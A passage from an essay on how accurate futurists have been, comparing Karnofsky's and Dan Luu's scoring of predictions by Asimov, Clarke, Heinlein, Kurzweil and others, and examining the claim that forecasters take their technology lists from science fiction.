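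Denain and Ho admit that they picked these cases to support their argument, and that a full list of attempts might look much worse. One failure is the historian Henry Adams's 1904 "Law of Acceleration", which *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes as an early version of the technological singularity. Unlike Tsiolkovsky, who had an equation for how a rocket works, Adams only extrapolated a trend. He thought coal output had doubled every ten years, and predicted from this that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. If coal output had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown several thousandfold since 1900, but it has grown about twelvefold.

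Two writers have tried to measure how accurate futurists are, and they disagree. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky asked Arb Research to score non-fiction predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and Karnofsky's main figures cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He could give a percentage score to only three of those he examined, because most of the others were too vague or wrote about dates too far off to check.

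| Forecaster | Who published the score | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | Karnofsky | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Karnofsky | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | Karnofsky | 32% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Luu | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | Luu | 10% |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Luu counts a near miss as wrong and requires every part of a prediction to come true. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. If all of those counted as wrong, Asimov would score 35%, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 28%. Luu acknowledges that these scores are still far above those of the futurists Luu assessed. The choice of people therefore explains more of the gap than the treatment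 of near misses.

Luu also accuses Karnofsky of "rounding up". Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record "mediocre" to "fine", partly on the basis of a project in which volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019. By Luu's count, the average rating was "true" for only three of them. Graders can also be too harsh. In 1949, Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited Earth twelve years later. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that Arb had marked Heinlein's prediction wrong.

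Luu found that the better forecasters, such as Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft, knew their subjects in depth, while the worst applied one big idea, often exponential growth, to everything. He chose the good forecasters from memory, so his evidence is only suggestive. Still, it favours estimating the cost of a particular machine over extending a trend, which is what Forethought did when it extended learning curves across a billionfold increase in robots.

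A detailed model can still contain a hidden guess. Luu criticises a forecast of transformative AI by 2100 whose probability ranged from 34% to 88%, depending mostly on the assumed fall in computing prices. He thinks that assumption had no good basis. Construction times are a similar weak point in Binder's solar design, which is a reason to quote its results as a range.

By Arb's scoring, the three writers together were right in 51% of their clear predictions about what technology would be able to do, but in only 35% of those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Each writer did better on the first kind. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser similarly reports that futurists have been much better at judging what is feasible than at predicting dates or social consequences. Predicting what an AI would choose to build is probably closer to predicting social consequences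 than to judging feasibility.

### Futures borrowed from science fiction

Some critics think forecasters have taken their list of future technologies from novels. When the investor Peter Thiel was asked in 2009 what people could build to change the world, he recommended science-fiction books from the 1950s and 60s as a "menu" (Becker 2025). His examples included robots, nanotechnology, AI and the development of outer space. Becker writes that the leading science-fiction writers of that period, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, wrote mainly about a future in space. Clarke argued in 1951 that the human mind would stagnate without interplanetary travel, a view that Jeff Bezos later echoed.

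The political scientist Henry Farrell, reviewing Becker's book, traces these visions to a mixture of science fiction and analytic philosophy (Farrell 2026, *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*). Nathan Goldwag sees them as products of mid-century America, with its cheap fossil fuels and vast state spending on research (reported in Elbein 2025, *The Fatal Allure of Yesterday's Tomorrows*). The novelist Charles Stross writes in Scientific American that writers like him recycle earlier writers' material to entertain readers, and that any foresight is a coincidence (*Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction ...*).

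An idea can come from a novel and still be correct. Dyson took the idea of putting collectors around a star from a Stapledon novel, but such collectors would still gather energy. The criticism that these ideas come from fiction also barely affects Binder's growth rates, which come from US industrial accounts.

It is stronger as an explanation of which technologies forecasters consider. Novelists need characters that readers care about, so their spaceships have cabins and corridors and their planets have settlers. A forecaster who takes the spaceship from fiction may also assume that it has a cabin. Few novelists would write about plastic film fastened to a desert, or a billion metal sheds that each contain a small robot and a lathe, so a forecaster who chose technologies from fiction would probably never estimate the cost of either. Forecasters can reduce this bias by starting from jobs almost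 any large industry would have to do, such as collecting energy, moving material and getting rid of heat, and then estimating the cost of several ways to do each.
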